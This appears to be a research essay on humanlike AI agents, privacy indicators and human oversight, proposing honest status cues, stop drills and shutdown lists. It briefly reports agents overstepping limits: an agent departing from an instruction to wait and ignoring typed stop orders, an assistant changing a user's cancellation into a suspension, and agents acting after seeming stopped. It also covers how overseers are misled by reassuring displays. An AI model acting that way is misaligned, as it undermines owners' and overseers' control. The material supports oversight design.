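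Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less about humanlike characters. Shneiderman thought that such characters deceive users, make software less predictable and reduce users' control. He quoted an earlier text in which Maes expected agents to appear as living things on the screen and to convey their state through facial expressions or body language. Maes said this came from separate research, and agreed that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible and didn't need a "little cute character on the screen". Shneiderman conceded that software could adapt itself out of sight, as a car engine does, provided that what the user sees stays predictable, but he conceded nothing about characters.

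Maes may have given up the earlier idea too easily. If a character's expression conveyed the agent's state, it would work as a gauge that people could read without training. But most mascots' expressions have no fixed connection to what the agent is doing.

Her defence of agents was also narrower than it may seem now. She had chosen tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she doubted that agents could always be right. Her defence does not cover an agent that deletes email or signs contracts. She also wanted interfaces in which the user "feels in control or has control", which treats perceived and actual control as interchangeable. Shneiderman, too, spoke of making users feel in control. A designer who aims only for that feeling could produce it with a mascot that freezes on command, even if the system behind it keeps running.

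### Lights that people miss

Shneiderman ended by asking for studies of real users doing real tasks. Some of the most useful concern the small light beside a laptop's webcam. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on whether people notice it.

The first study involved 98 people who thought it was about how people do various tasks on a computer. They read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk, and at a random moment the webcam recorded them for ten seconds with its blue light on. It recorded them again while they filled in a paper test in front of the laptop. Asked later whether anything unexpected had happened, 28% mentioned the light or the webcam for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper test. When they could pick from a list of events, 45% picked the light for the computer task and 5% for the paper test. The recordings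 support these answers, since 49% of people looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper test.

In the second experiment, 81 people watched a talk and then did the paper test. For about half of them, a large red camera symbol also flashed on the screen whenever the webcam came on.

| Picked from a list of events | Light only | Light and red symbol |
|---|---|---|
| The light or symbol appeared, during the talk | 41% | 93% |
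| The light or symbol appeared, during the paper test | 5% | 59% |
| The webcam began recording, during the talk | 38% | 25% |
| The webcam began recording, during the paper test | 5% | 18% |

The symbol made people far more likely to notice that something had happened, but it didn't measurably change how many reported that the camera was recording. Some remembered only red arrows or shapes. Others may have ticked only the first correct answer, so the table probably understates how many understood. Still, people could easily notice a mascot glowing or putting on headphones without understanding what it means.

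These results concern awareness of a sensor. Portnoff and colleagues didn't ask whether people who missed the light were confident that the webcam was off, so the experiments show that a light often fails to correct a mistake but don't show that it causes one. Software drew the red symbol, so an intruder with full control of the laptop could have hidden it. The researchers prefer hardware indicators for this reason, though they also cite an attack on older Mac laptops that recorded video without turning on the light.

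### Shutters, switches and hinges

An indicator light leaves people unsure whether a device is really off. In *Tangible Privacy*, Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 19 people as they examined two devices they were unfamiliar with, Google's Nest Cam and Amazon's Echo Show. People could generally tell when a device was on, but they were much less sure that it was ever off, because it might be on standby and still listening.

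Some of their guesses were wrong. People tended to read a red light as "stopped", but on the Nest Cam it meant the light itself was faulty, and the camera could still be recording. One person saw no microphone on the Nest Cam and concluded it had none. Almost everyone objected to the Nest Cam in a bedroom, but only three objected to the Echo Show, which also has a camera. Neither device had a face, but several people thought of the Echo Show as something to talk to, and a few believed it couldn't record video at all. That last belief is clearly false, and it came from the device's apparent purpose.

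Seventeen of the 19 participants preferred more physical controls, such as a real off button or a shutter. One wanted a shutter "like an eyelid". A robot that closes its eyes while it keeps recording is a standard example of dishonest anthropomorphism, but an opaque eyelid over the lens would make the same gesture honest about the camera, though the microphone would still work. Participants had few ideas for blocking the microphone beyond a blanket, which probably wouldn't stop the sound.

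Ahmad and colleagues call a control "tangible privacy" if people can operate or perceive it by touch and it leaves them in no doubt. This includes a lens cap but not an indicator light. Their evidence is what people said they wanted, and they didn't test a shutter. A follow-up paper, *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants* (Ahmad, Akter and colleagues, 2022), also measured opinion. In its online experiment, 261 people considered built-in physical controls more trustworthy and usable than the alternatives.

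Owners also have to use the control. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018) found that people with smart speakers rarely used the mute button or the audio logs, which they considered cumbersome. In *Smart Webcam Cover*, Do, Park and colleagues (2021) tried to remove some of that effort with a film over the lens that is opaque unless a current runs through it. The user presses a button to clear the film, and it turns opaque again automatically when a small sensor detects that the webcam's light has gone out. The film would therefore also block the view of an intruder who disabled the light to record in secret.

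*Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cover and Candid Mic, a microphone in a hinged case. Candid Mic gets all its power from light-sensitive cells through a visible wire across the hinge, so users can see that closing the case breaks the circuit. In small experiments, 20 people trusted the cover more than a manual one, and 16 people trusted Candid Mic more than an ordinary smart speaker.

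Those 20 people already used webcam covers, and the 16 were already worried about secret recording, so the experiments tested whether a design reassures suspicious people. They didn't test whether it would alert overconfident people. They also measured only whether people believed in the protection, so a fake Candid Mic with a hinge that disconnected nothing might have scored just as well. Comparing the two would show whether people can tell real protection from fake. Physical protection can mislead people. For example, Do and colleagues mention metal sleeves for contactless cards, which may not fully block the signal.

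These designs cover only data collection, because users normally can't access the systems that transfer, store and process the data. They therefore leave out most of an agent like Muse.

### Explaining the system

Designers could instead tell people about the parts of the system they can't see. Stenzel and colleagues gave students two false explanations of a key-pressing robot, and these changed how the students responded to it. So an explanation can correct false confidence or create it, depending on who writes it. Personal detail seems to help, since the cards that Cuadra and colleagues tailored to each older adult prompted concerns that people hadn't raised before.

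Explanations can also go out of date without people noticing, as in the virtual interviews run by Zhang and colleagues. Portnoff and colleagues suggest explaining a webcam indicator once, the first time someone uses it, though they suspect people would close the message unread. A single explanation might be enough for a light whose meaning never changes, but an agent gains accounts and starts new jobs from week to week, so its owner needs something that reflects those changes.

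### What makes a cue honest

A cue is honest when the mechanism forces it to be true. Suppose a camera can't draw power unless the light beside it does too. If the light is off, the camera is off, whatever the software does. But if a program switches the light and the camera separately, the camera could be on while the light is off. The two lights look identical, so a buyer can't tell which kind they have. Similarly, the ring on NEO's head glows while a remote operator is connected, but its value to a guest depends on whether an operator could connect with the ring dark.

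People can distrust or misread even an honest cue. Do and colleagues report that people distrust the mute buttons on smart speakers, and can do so even when the button fully prevents recording, because they can't see that it works. The padlock in a web browser correctly shows that the connection is secure, but according to Portnoff and colleagues, people often take it to mean that the website itself is secure. Similarly, a desk robot's closed eyelid could correctly show that its camera is covered, and someone could wrongly conclude that it isn't listening either.

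An avatar is harder to make honest than a light, because software draws it and no wire connects it to anything. The closest equivalent is to tie the avatar's behavior to whatever enforces a limit. Muse's Sentinel, for example, has to approve everything the agent sends to the internet. If the avatar slept only while Sentinel was blocking everything, a sleeping avatar would mean that the agent couldn't act on any outside account. The owner would have to trust Meta that the avatar really reflected what Sentinel was doing, which is a weaker guarantee than a broken circuit. A separate company can provide a stronger guarantee. Once an email provider has withdrawn an agent's access, the agent can't use that access to send mail, whatever its avatar is doing.

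Most proposals for dealing with anthropomorphism have a broader aim. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) sort 21 concerns into five groups: epistemic, affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional. They review responses in design, communication, education, institutional practice and governance, and argue for describing AI systems by their demonstrated capacities. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits.

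Researchers have tested only some of these approaches on beliefs about where a system is, what it can reach and whether it will stop. The studies of lights and covers test design, and the robot experiment tests communication, though it measured reaction times. Education and governance seem not to have been tested on these beliefs. Freire and colleagues also doubt that knowing something is a computer stops people from responding to it as if it had a mind, because fluent language is enough to give that impression. If so, removing the face would remove one misleading cue but leave fluent language, which is a strong one.

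### Bodies that inform

Removing the body could also take away something useful. *Comparing Social Robot, Screen and Voice Interfaces for Smart-Home Control* reports a 2017 experiment by Luria, Hoffman and Zuckerman in which 42 students tried four ways of running a simulated smart home: a small robot called Vyo, a voice-controlled speaker, a wall-mounted touchscreen and a phone app. The students copied words from one wall to another until a knock at the door signaled that they had a chore to do, such as turning on the dishwasher. With Vyo, they turned a device on by placing its icon on the robot's turntable and off by removing the icon. Hidden operators ran the robot and the speaker.

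Afterwards, 61% said the robot had made it easiest to remember what was on, compared with 21% for the speaker and 9% for each screen. Most said the speaker had made it hardest. In interviews, the students felt most in control with the familiar screens and least with the speaker. They were also uneasy about the robot, and one said that "it can do its own thing", though it had only carried out their commands. The robot seemed to make people feel better informed than a screen did, but less in control.

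The study doesn't show whether the students were actually better informed. After each round, the researchers asked them which devices were on, but only to prompt their memory, and didn't check the answers. Reinders and colleagues later cited the study as showing greater situational awareness with a robot, which the evidence doesn't establish. The students also gave much of the credit to seeing and handling the icons, so a plain tray of icons might have worked as well. An icon also shows what the user asked for rather than what the device is doing, so if somebody turned the dishwasher off by hand, its icon would presumably stay on the turntable.

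The argument for bodies is stronger for people who can't use a visual display. During the 1997 debate, an audience member asked what Shneiderman's diagrams offered someone who was blind, or over 65 with a narrow field of view, and he accepted that such users would need alternatives. Reinders and colleagues gave 12 blind or low-vision people two versions of talking models. In the livelier version, the models introduced themselves and spoke in the first person from a speaker inside the base, and the part that was "talking" vibrated in the user's hand. People found this version more engaging, but its effect on trust was inconclusive. A similar vibration could also signal that an agent is still working.

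People with little technical knowledge may also need the AI system to have a body, because they are unlikely to look for a list of server processes, but most can see whether a character is awake. This is a good reason to keep the character and to be strict about when it can be shown asleep.

### A status panel for an agent with an avatar

*EmBARDiment* (Bovo, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that appears in a headset as a cute character and moves among the user's open windows, following the user's gaze. When the user asks a question, OpenAI's GPT-4 receives it along with up to 250 words that the user has just read. Google's services transcribe the speech and extract the text from each window. The avatar's position is therefore a fair guide to what GPT-4 receives, but it does not show that a second company processes the rest of the page.

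The design below is an untested proposal. A hypothetical agent called Pip appears as a bird on a small desk display and can use its owner's email, calendar and phone-company account.

| Question | What the panel shows | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | "On company A's servers. Company B transcribes your speech. Only the bird, camera and microphone are here." | The device's record of every address it sends data to, and the companies' disclosures about where the data goes next |
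| Which accounts can it use? | "Email: read and send. Calendar: read. Phone company: change your plan." | Each provider's own list of permissions |
| What is still running? | "Two jobs now, one at 6 pm. Updated 4 seconds ago." | The program on the server that starts and ends jobs |
| Who else has access? | "Your partner. Company A's support staff, who last opened your data on Tuesday." | The storage system's access log |
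| What does "stop" stop? | "Quiet: Pip's voice. Stop jobs: all work, including the 6 pm job. Cut off: Pip's use of your accounts." | Confirmation from whatever carries out each command |

Suppose Pip is negotiating a phone bill and answering email, with a third job scheduled for 6 pm, when the owner says "stop" at 10:02. The bird goes quiet but stays awake, and the panel shows "Stopping 3 jobs". The bird closes its eyes only when the server confirms that the two current jobs have ended and the third has been cancelled. If no confirmation arrives within ten seconds, the bird stays awake and the panel offers to cut off Pip's access. That request goes to the email provider and the phone company, so it doesn't depend on Pip. The panel also lists what stopping can't undo, such as a message Pip sent at 10:01.

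The bird's eyes would show only whether jobs were running. A sliding cover over the camera and a switch that visibly breaks the microphone's circuit would show whether the sensors could record. Without these controls, an owner might assume they had privacy when the bird was asleep, as participants did when an augmented-reality assistant left the room.

Shneiderman advised designers to start with an overview and give details on demand. For Pip, the overview could be a single line under the bird, such as "2 jobs running, 3 accounts open", with the full panel one tap away. The line has to be visible all the time because smart speaker owners rarely looked at their logs.

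The panel could still mislead people. They might notice the line but not understand it, as happened with the red camera symbol. Someone who reads "3 accounts" may assume that Pip can reach nothing else, but anyone who controls an email account can often use it to reset passwords for other accounts. The entry for email should therefore include a warning. The panel would also be only as reliable as its records. DJI's servers treated Sammy Azdoufal as the owner of thousands of vacuums, and a panel that relied on those servers might have shown the real owners nothing unusual.

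## What is known about professional overseers, and what oversight rules ask of them

A status panel like the one proposed for Pip helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. At home that person is the owner, but in a company or a control room it may be someone whose job is to supervise the system. Trained supervisors might be harder to mislead because they know more about how the system works, but their mistakes can affect many more people.

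Nearly all the evidence on embodiment comes from students, online volunteers and ordinary users. Researchers would need to have trained operators oversee the same system with and without a body to find out whether the body misleads professionals. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but the search for one was short (two queries on arXiv, one on PubMed and two on the open web) and could easily have missed a study in a military or industrial journal.

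### The nearest experiments

The fire exercise run by Robb and colleagues comes closest to the work of professional overseers, because directing remote robots through a robot head or a smart speaker is real supervisory work. But nearly all the participants were students, and each session lasted about four minutes.

Trust scores were almost the same for the head and the speaker, but eye-tracking glasses showed that people spent longer looking at the head. The researchers count this as engagement, but it could also distract an overseer, because the map and the robots' camera views were on a separate display. The head did turn towards that display while the robots were working, which may have led people to look back at the map and camera views.

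Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), in *Is It My Looks?*, tested 61 students at a US military school who were training for a relevant profession. In an online simulation, the students searched 15 buildings in each of eight towns. A robot scouted ahead and told them whether each building was safe, and it was wrong about three of the 15. The robot looked like a dog in some missions and like a machine on wheels in others, but the study had no version without a body.

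After the first mission, students trusted the machine-like robot more than the dog (4.39 against 3.58 on a seven-point scale). The difference was not significant from the second mission on, and the robot's looks never measurably affected how often students followed its advice. This is encouraging, but the students found out whether the robot had been right each time they entered a building. Someone overseeing an agent that answers email rarely gets such quick feedback.

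What the robot told the students mattered much more than its looks. In half the missions, it also said how confident it was, for example 78%. In those missions, students followed its advice less often (78.9% of the time, against 89.3% without the confidence figure) and made the right decision more often (85.1% against 69%). They also felt that they understood its decision-making better, even though fewer of them could say which of its parts were faulty (28% against 41%).

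Aviation researchers have tested AI with professionals. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that 21 commercial pilots tried an assistant in a cockpit simulator in autumn 2025. The study examined trust, workload and how much pilots need to know about the AI. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes tests of how air traffic controllers work with AI that explains itself. Neither description mentions comparing systems with and without a face or character.

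### Supervising agents that have no body

Many of the agents that people supervise at work have no avatar, only text and a browser window. Studies of these agents can't show what effect an avatar has, but they do show how far people's sense of control can differ from their actual control without one.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. One example is a pre-ticked box that agrees to share the user's data. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people, none of them recruited as professional overseers, did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser.

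In Tang and colleagues' table, supervised agents did better than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, matched them at 100% in four, and did worse in two. However, Tang and colleagues write that the agents did better in 14.

Much of the gain may also be due to the agent rather than its supervisors. When Operator ran alone, it avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. With a supervisor, the success rate was at least 90% in each of those 11 tasks, but only 25% to 82% in the other five. This suggests that asking a human is a weak safeguard against the tricks an agent can't handle. It doesn't show that the supervisors were careless, because those five tricks were also hard for people working alone.

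Several participants said they wanted more control, for instance when the agent picked a product without asking which one they preferred. This evidence comes from interviews, because the researchers didn't measure perceived control on a scale. Participants got better results while feeling less in control, and they did have less control. They were watching recordings, which they could pause or skip, so they couldn't change the agent's actions.

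Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Some examined only the product the agent had chosen and didn't notice manipulative claims about the others. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a set of three studies, with confidence rising but results not improving. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps so that the user can check them.

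In the first study, people ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six people noticed.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished job. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

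For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the usual display and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages the researchers report.

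| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when they caught a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose slightly with the new display, from 73% to 77%, but only because nobody using it rejected a right answer. People missed just as many errors as with the usual display and felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted. Low confidence was therefore no longer a hint of an error, whereas with the usual display people were less sure of these answers than of the right ones they accepted.

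The rise in confidence about missed errors is based on only 11 answers for each display, so its size is very uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks contributed to the rise. The display ticked any requirement that had been met according to the agent's own record, even if that record was wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap among 36 people who checked an agent's code. Their confidence was about the same for every task, though the share of defects they found varied a lot. They ran tests and read the output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect. The study therefore distinguishes between how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether their oversight works.

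Having the final say doesn't guarantee control either. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment with 360 people on what happens when an assistant uses its past conversations with someone as a reason to change what they asked for. In one version, the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it. Yang reports that 75% of people sent the suspension letter. Some may have changed their minds, but 11 people who had pressed "send" themselves said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

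More actual control isn't always better, though. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people steering a remote robot along a path trusted it more when it did more of the steering. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) includes interviews with operators of search-and-rescue robots, who are closer to professional overseers than most participants in these studies. One recalled that operators had lost confidence in the robots' autonomy and taken control, which made the robots roll over and damaged them.

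### Could an avatar be one more shortcut?

Overseers miss errors partly because thorough checking takes more time and attention than they have. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents also makes people worse at it. When an agent keeps asking for permission, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. People who leave the work to an agent also lose practice at it, so they become less able to judge the result. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi base their argument on other people's research and report no experiment of their own.

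Mitchell and colleagues list several shortcuts that people use in place of checking. Some take fluent writing or citations as signs that an answer is accurate. Experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. These signs have some value, and nobody could work without some shortcuts. But a plan is written before the work starts, and the agent can depart from it, just as Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent departed from her instruction to wait.

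Like the green ticks, a calm, attentive avatar could reassure people without giving them any new evidence, and it is even quicker to take in than a plan. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants designed tools for overseeing an AI that grades students' answers. Some wanted the AI to appear as a colleague, partly so that they could share responsibility with it. The paper warns that an AI's appearance might affect how well people oversee it. People who feel that a colleague shares the responsibility may well check less, but the workshops didn't test this.

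There are good reasons to doubt that an avatar would affect experts much. Plans and test results have some connection to the quality of the work, but a developer has no reason to think an avatar's appearance does. The military students soon stopped caring what their robot looked like, and Holbrook and colleagues found no sign that people followed advice more when the robot was in the room. Professionals may also rarely look at the avatar. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers did little monitoring while their agents ran. They did much of their oversight earlier, when they configured the agent and planned the work with it.

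These doubts apply mainly to whether an avatar makes the agent's work seem better. An avatar more plausibly misleads overseers about what the agent is currently doing. A character that sits down and closes its eyes resembles a status light, and a busy supervisor tracking several agents could reasonably assume the designer meant it as one. That supervisor might be right to ignore the character when checking a spreadsheet but still make a serious mistake by relying on it to see whether the agent has stopped. This is a guess, since the studies of professionals don't measure it.

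### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring or grading exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A personal agent that answers its owner's email would normally not be covered, but the same agent could be if a company used it to rank job applicants.

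Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override, reverse or disregard it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

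The stop requirement applies to the system itself, so an avatar that froze while the system's jobs continued wouldn't satisfy it. "A safe state" is harder to define for an agent than for a machine with moving parts. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old insurance policy but not yet bought the new one, stopping it immediately could leave the customer uninsured.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at every decision. One such requirement is awareness of automation bias. The participants who felt surest about the errors they had missed might have passed a quiz on automation bias, but it isn't clear that this awareness would have helped them find the errors.

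The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the date Article 14 would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Organisations therefore need to check which timetable is in force for their type of system.

Article 14 refers to suitable "human-machine interface tools" but doesn't mention faces, characters or robot bodies. A regulator could perhaps argue that an avatar that misleads overseers makes the interface unsuitable. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That would prevent someone from mistaking an avatar for a human employee, but this disclosure wouldn't cover where the system runs or what it can reach.

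China's draft rules address humanlike design more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, images, audio or video. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to an AI and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would also have to make it easy to leave, and stop promptly when a user asks to leave with a button or keyword. Later versions may differ.

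An animated companion would clearly fall within the Chinese draft. A plush character that files expenses might not, because the definition depends on personality and emotional interaction, not a body. The right to leave protects people from a companion that begs them to stay, which is a different problem from an agent that keeps working after the conversation ends. Neither the draft nor Article 14 expressly requires a character's visible behaviour to match what the system behind it is doing.

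### Testing whether control works

Organisations can do more than the rules require by testing directly whether they can control their AI systems. The evidence gives reasons to try the practices below, but none of the studies discussed here measured whether drills or shutdown lists prevent harm.

In a timed stop drill, someone gives the agent a long, harmless task on test accounts, then tells the operator to stop it at a moment the operator doesn't expect. The clock should run until the last action recorded by the services the agent was using, because the avatar or chat window may show the agent as stopped before it has. Suppose the operator presses "stop" at 10:00:00, the avatar sits down a second later, and the mail server records the agent's last message at 10:00:41. If the agent was sending a message every five seconds, it sent about eight after it appeared to stop.

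It makes sense to test each control separately. Yue's typed orders failed but shutting down the program worked, and a single combined result would have hidden this difference. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop who arrives after the consequential change isn't a meaningful control, and that oversight needs a "stopping effect". A drill shows whether a control has that effect and how long it takes.

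Drills take up staff time and need test accounts that behave like the real ones. Practising on live work would be more realistic, but could leave orders or payments half finished. Drills also test only whether operators can stop an agent when told to, while in a real incident they first have to notice that something is wrong. Even if a control works in 20 drills out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the usual 95% standard.

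A shutdown list records everything that keeps running, or keeps its access, after each way of stopping the system. For an office agent, this might include scheduled jobs, messages waiting to go out, other agents it has started, passwords and access keys, stored data, and the provider's staff. The status panel proposed for Pip would show its owner some of this automatically. Operators need a version that includes the name of the person who can shut down each item and that they can still read if the agent's own software fails.

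Such a list is easy to write but tedious to maintain, because an agent may gain a new account at any time. It also includes only what its writers know about. Checking the records again an hour after each drill can reveal activity the list doesn't cover, but would miss a job scheduled for the following month.

Finally, organisations can judge oversight by how people perform rather than how confident they feel. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) likewise treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the trust people feel. Mitchell and colleagues discuss planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. An overseer who misses several might need a break, more training or a different task.

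Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against staff. Overseers may also learn to look for the planted errors and neglect other kinds. If an overseer misses a planted error, someone has to remove it before it reaches a customer. The method also needs many planted errors to give a clear answer. If an overseer catches 13 out of 24, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, too wide a range to tell a good overseer from a poor one.
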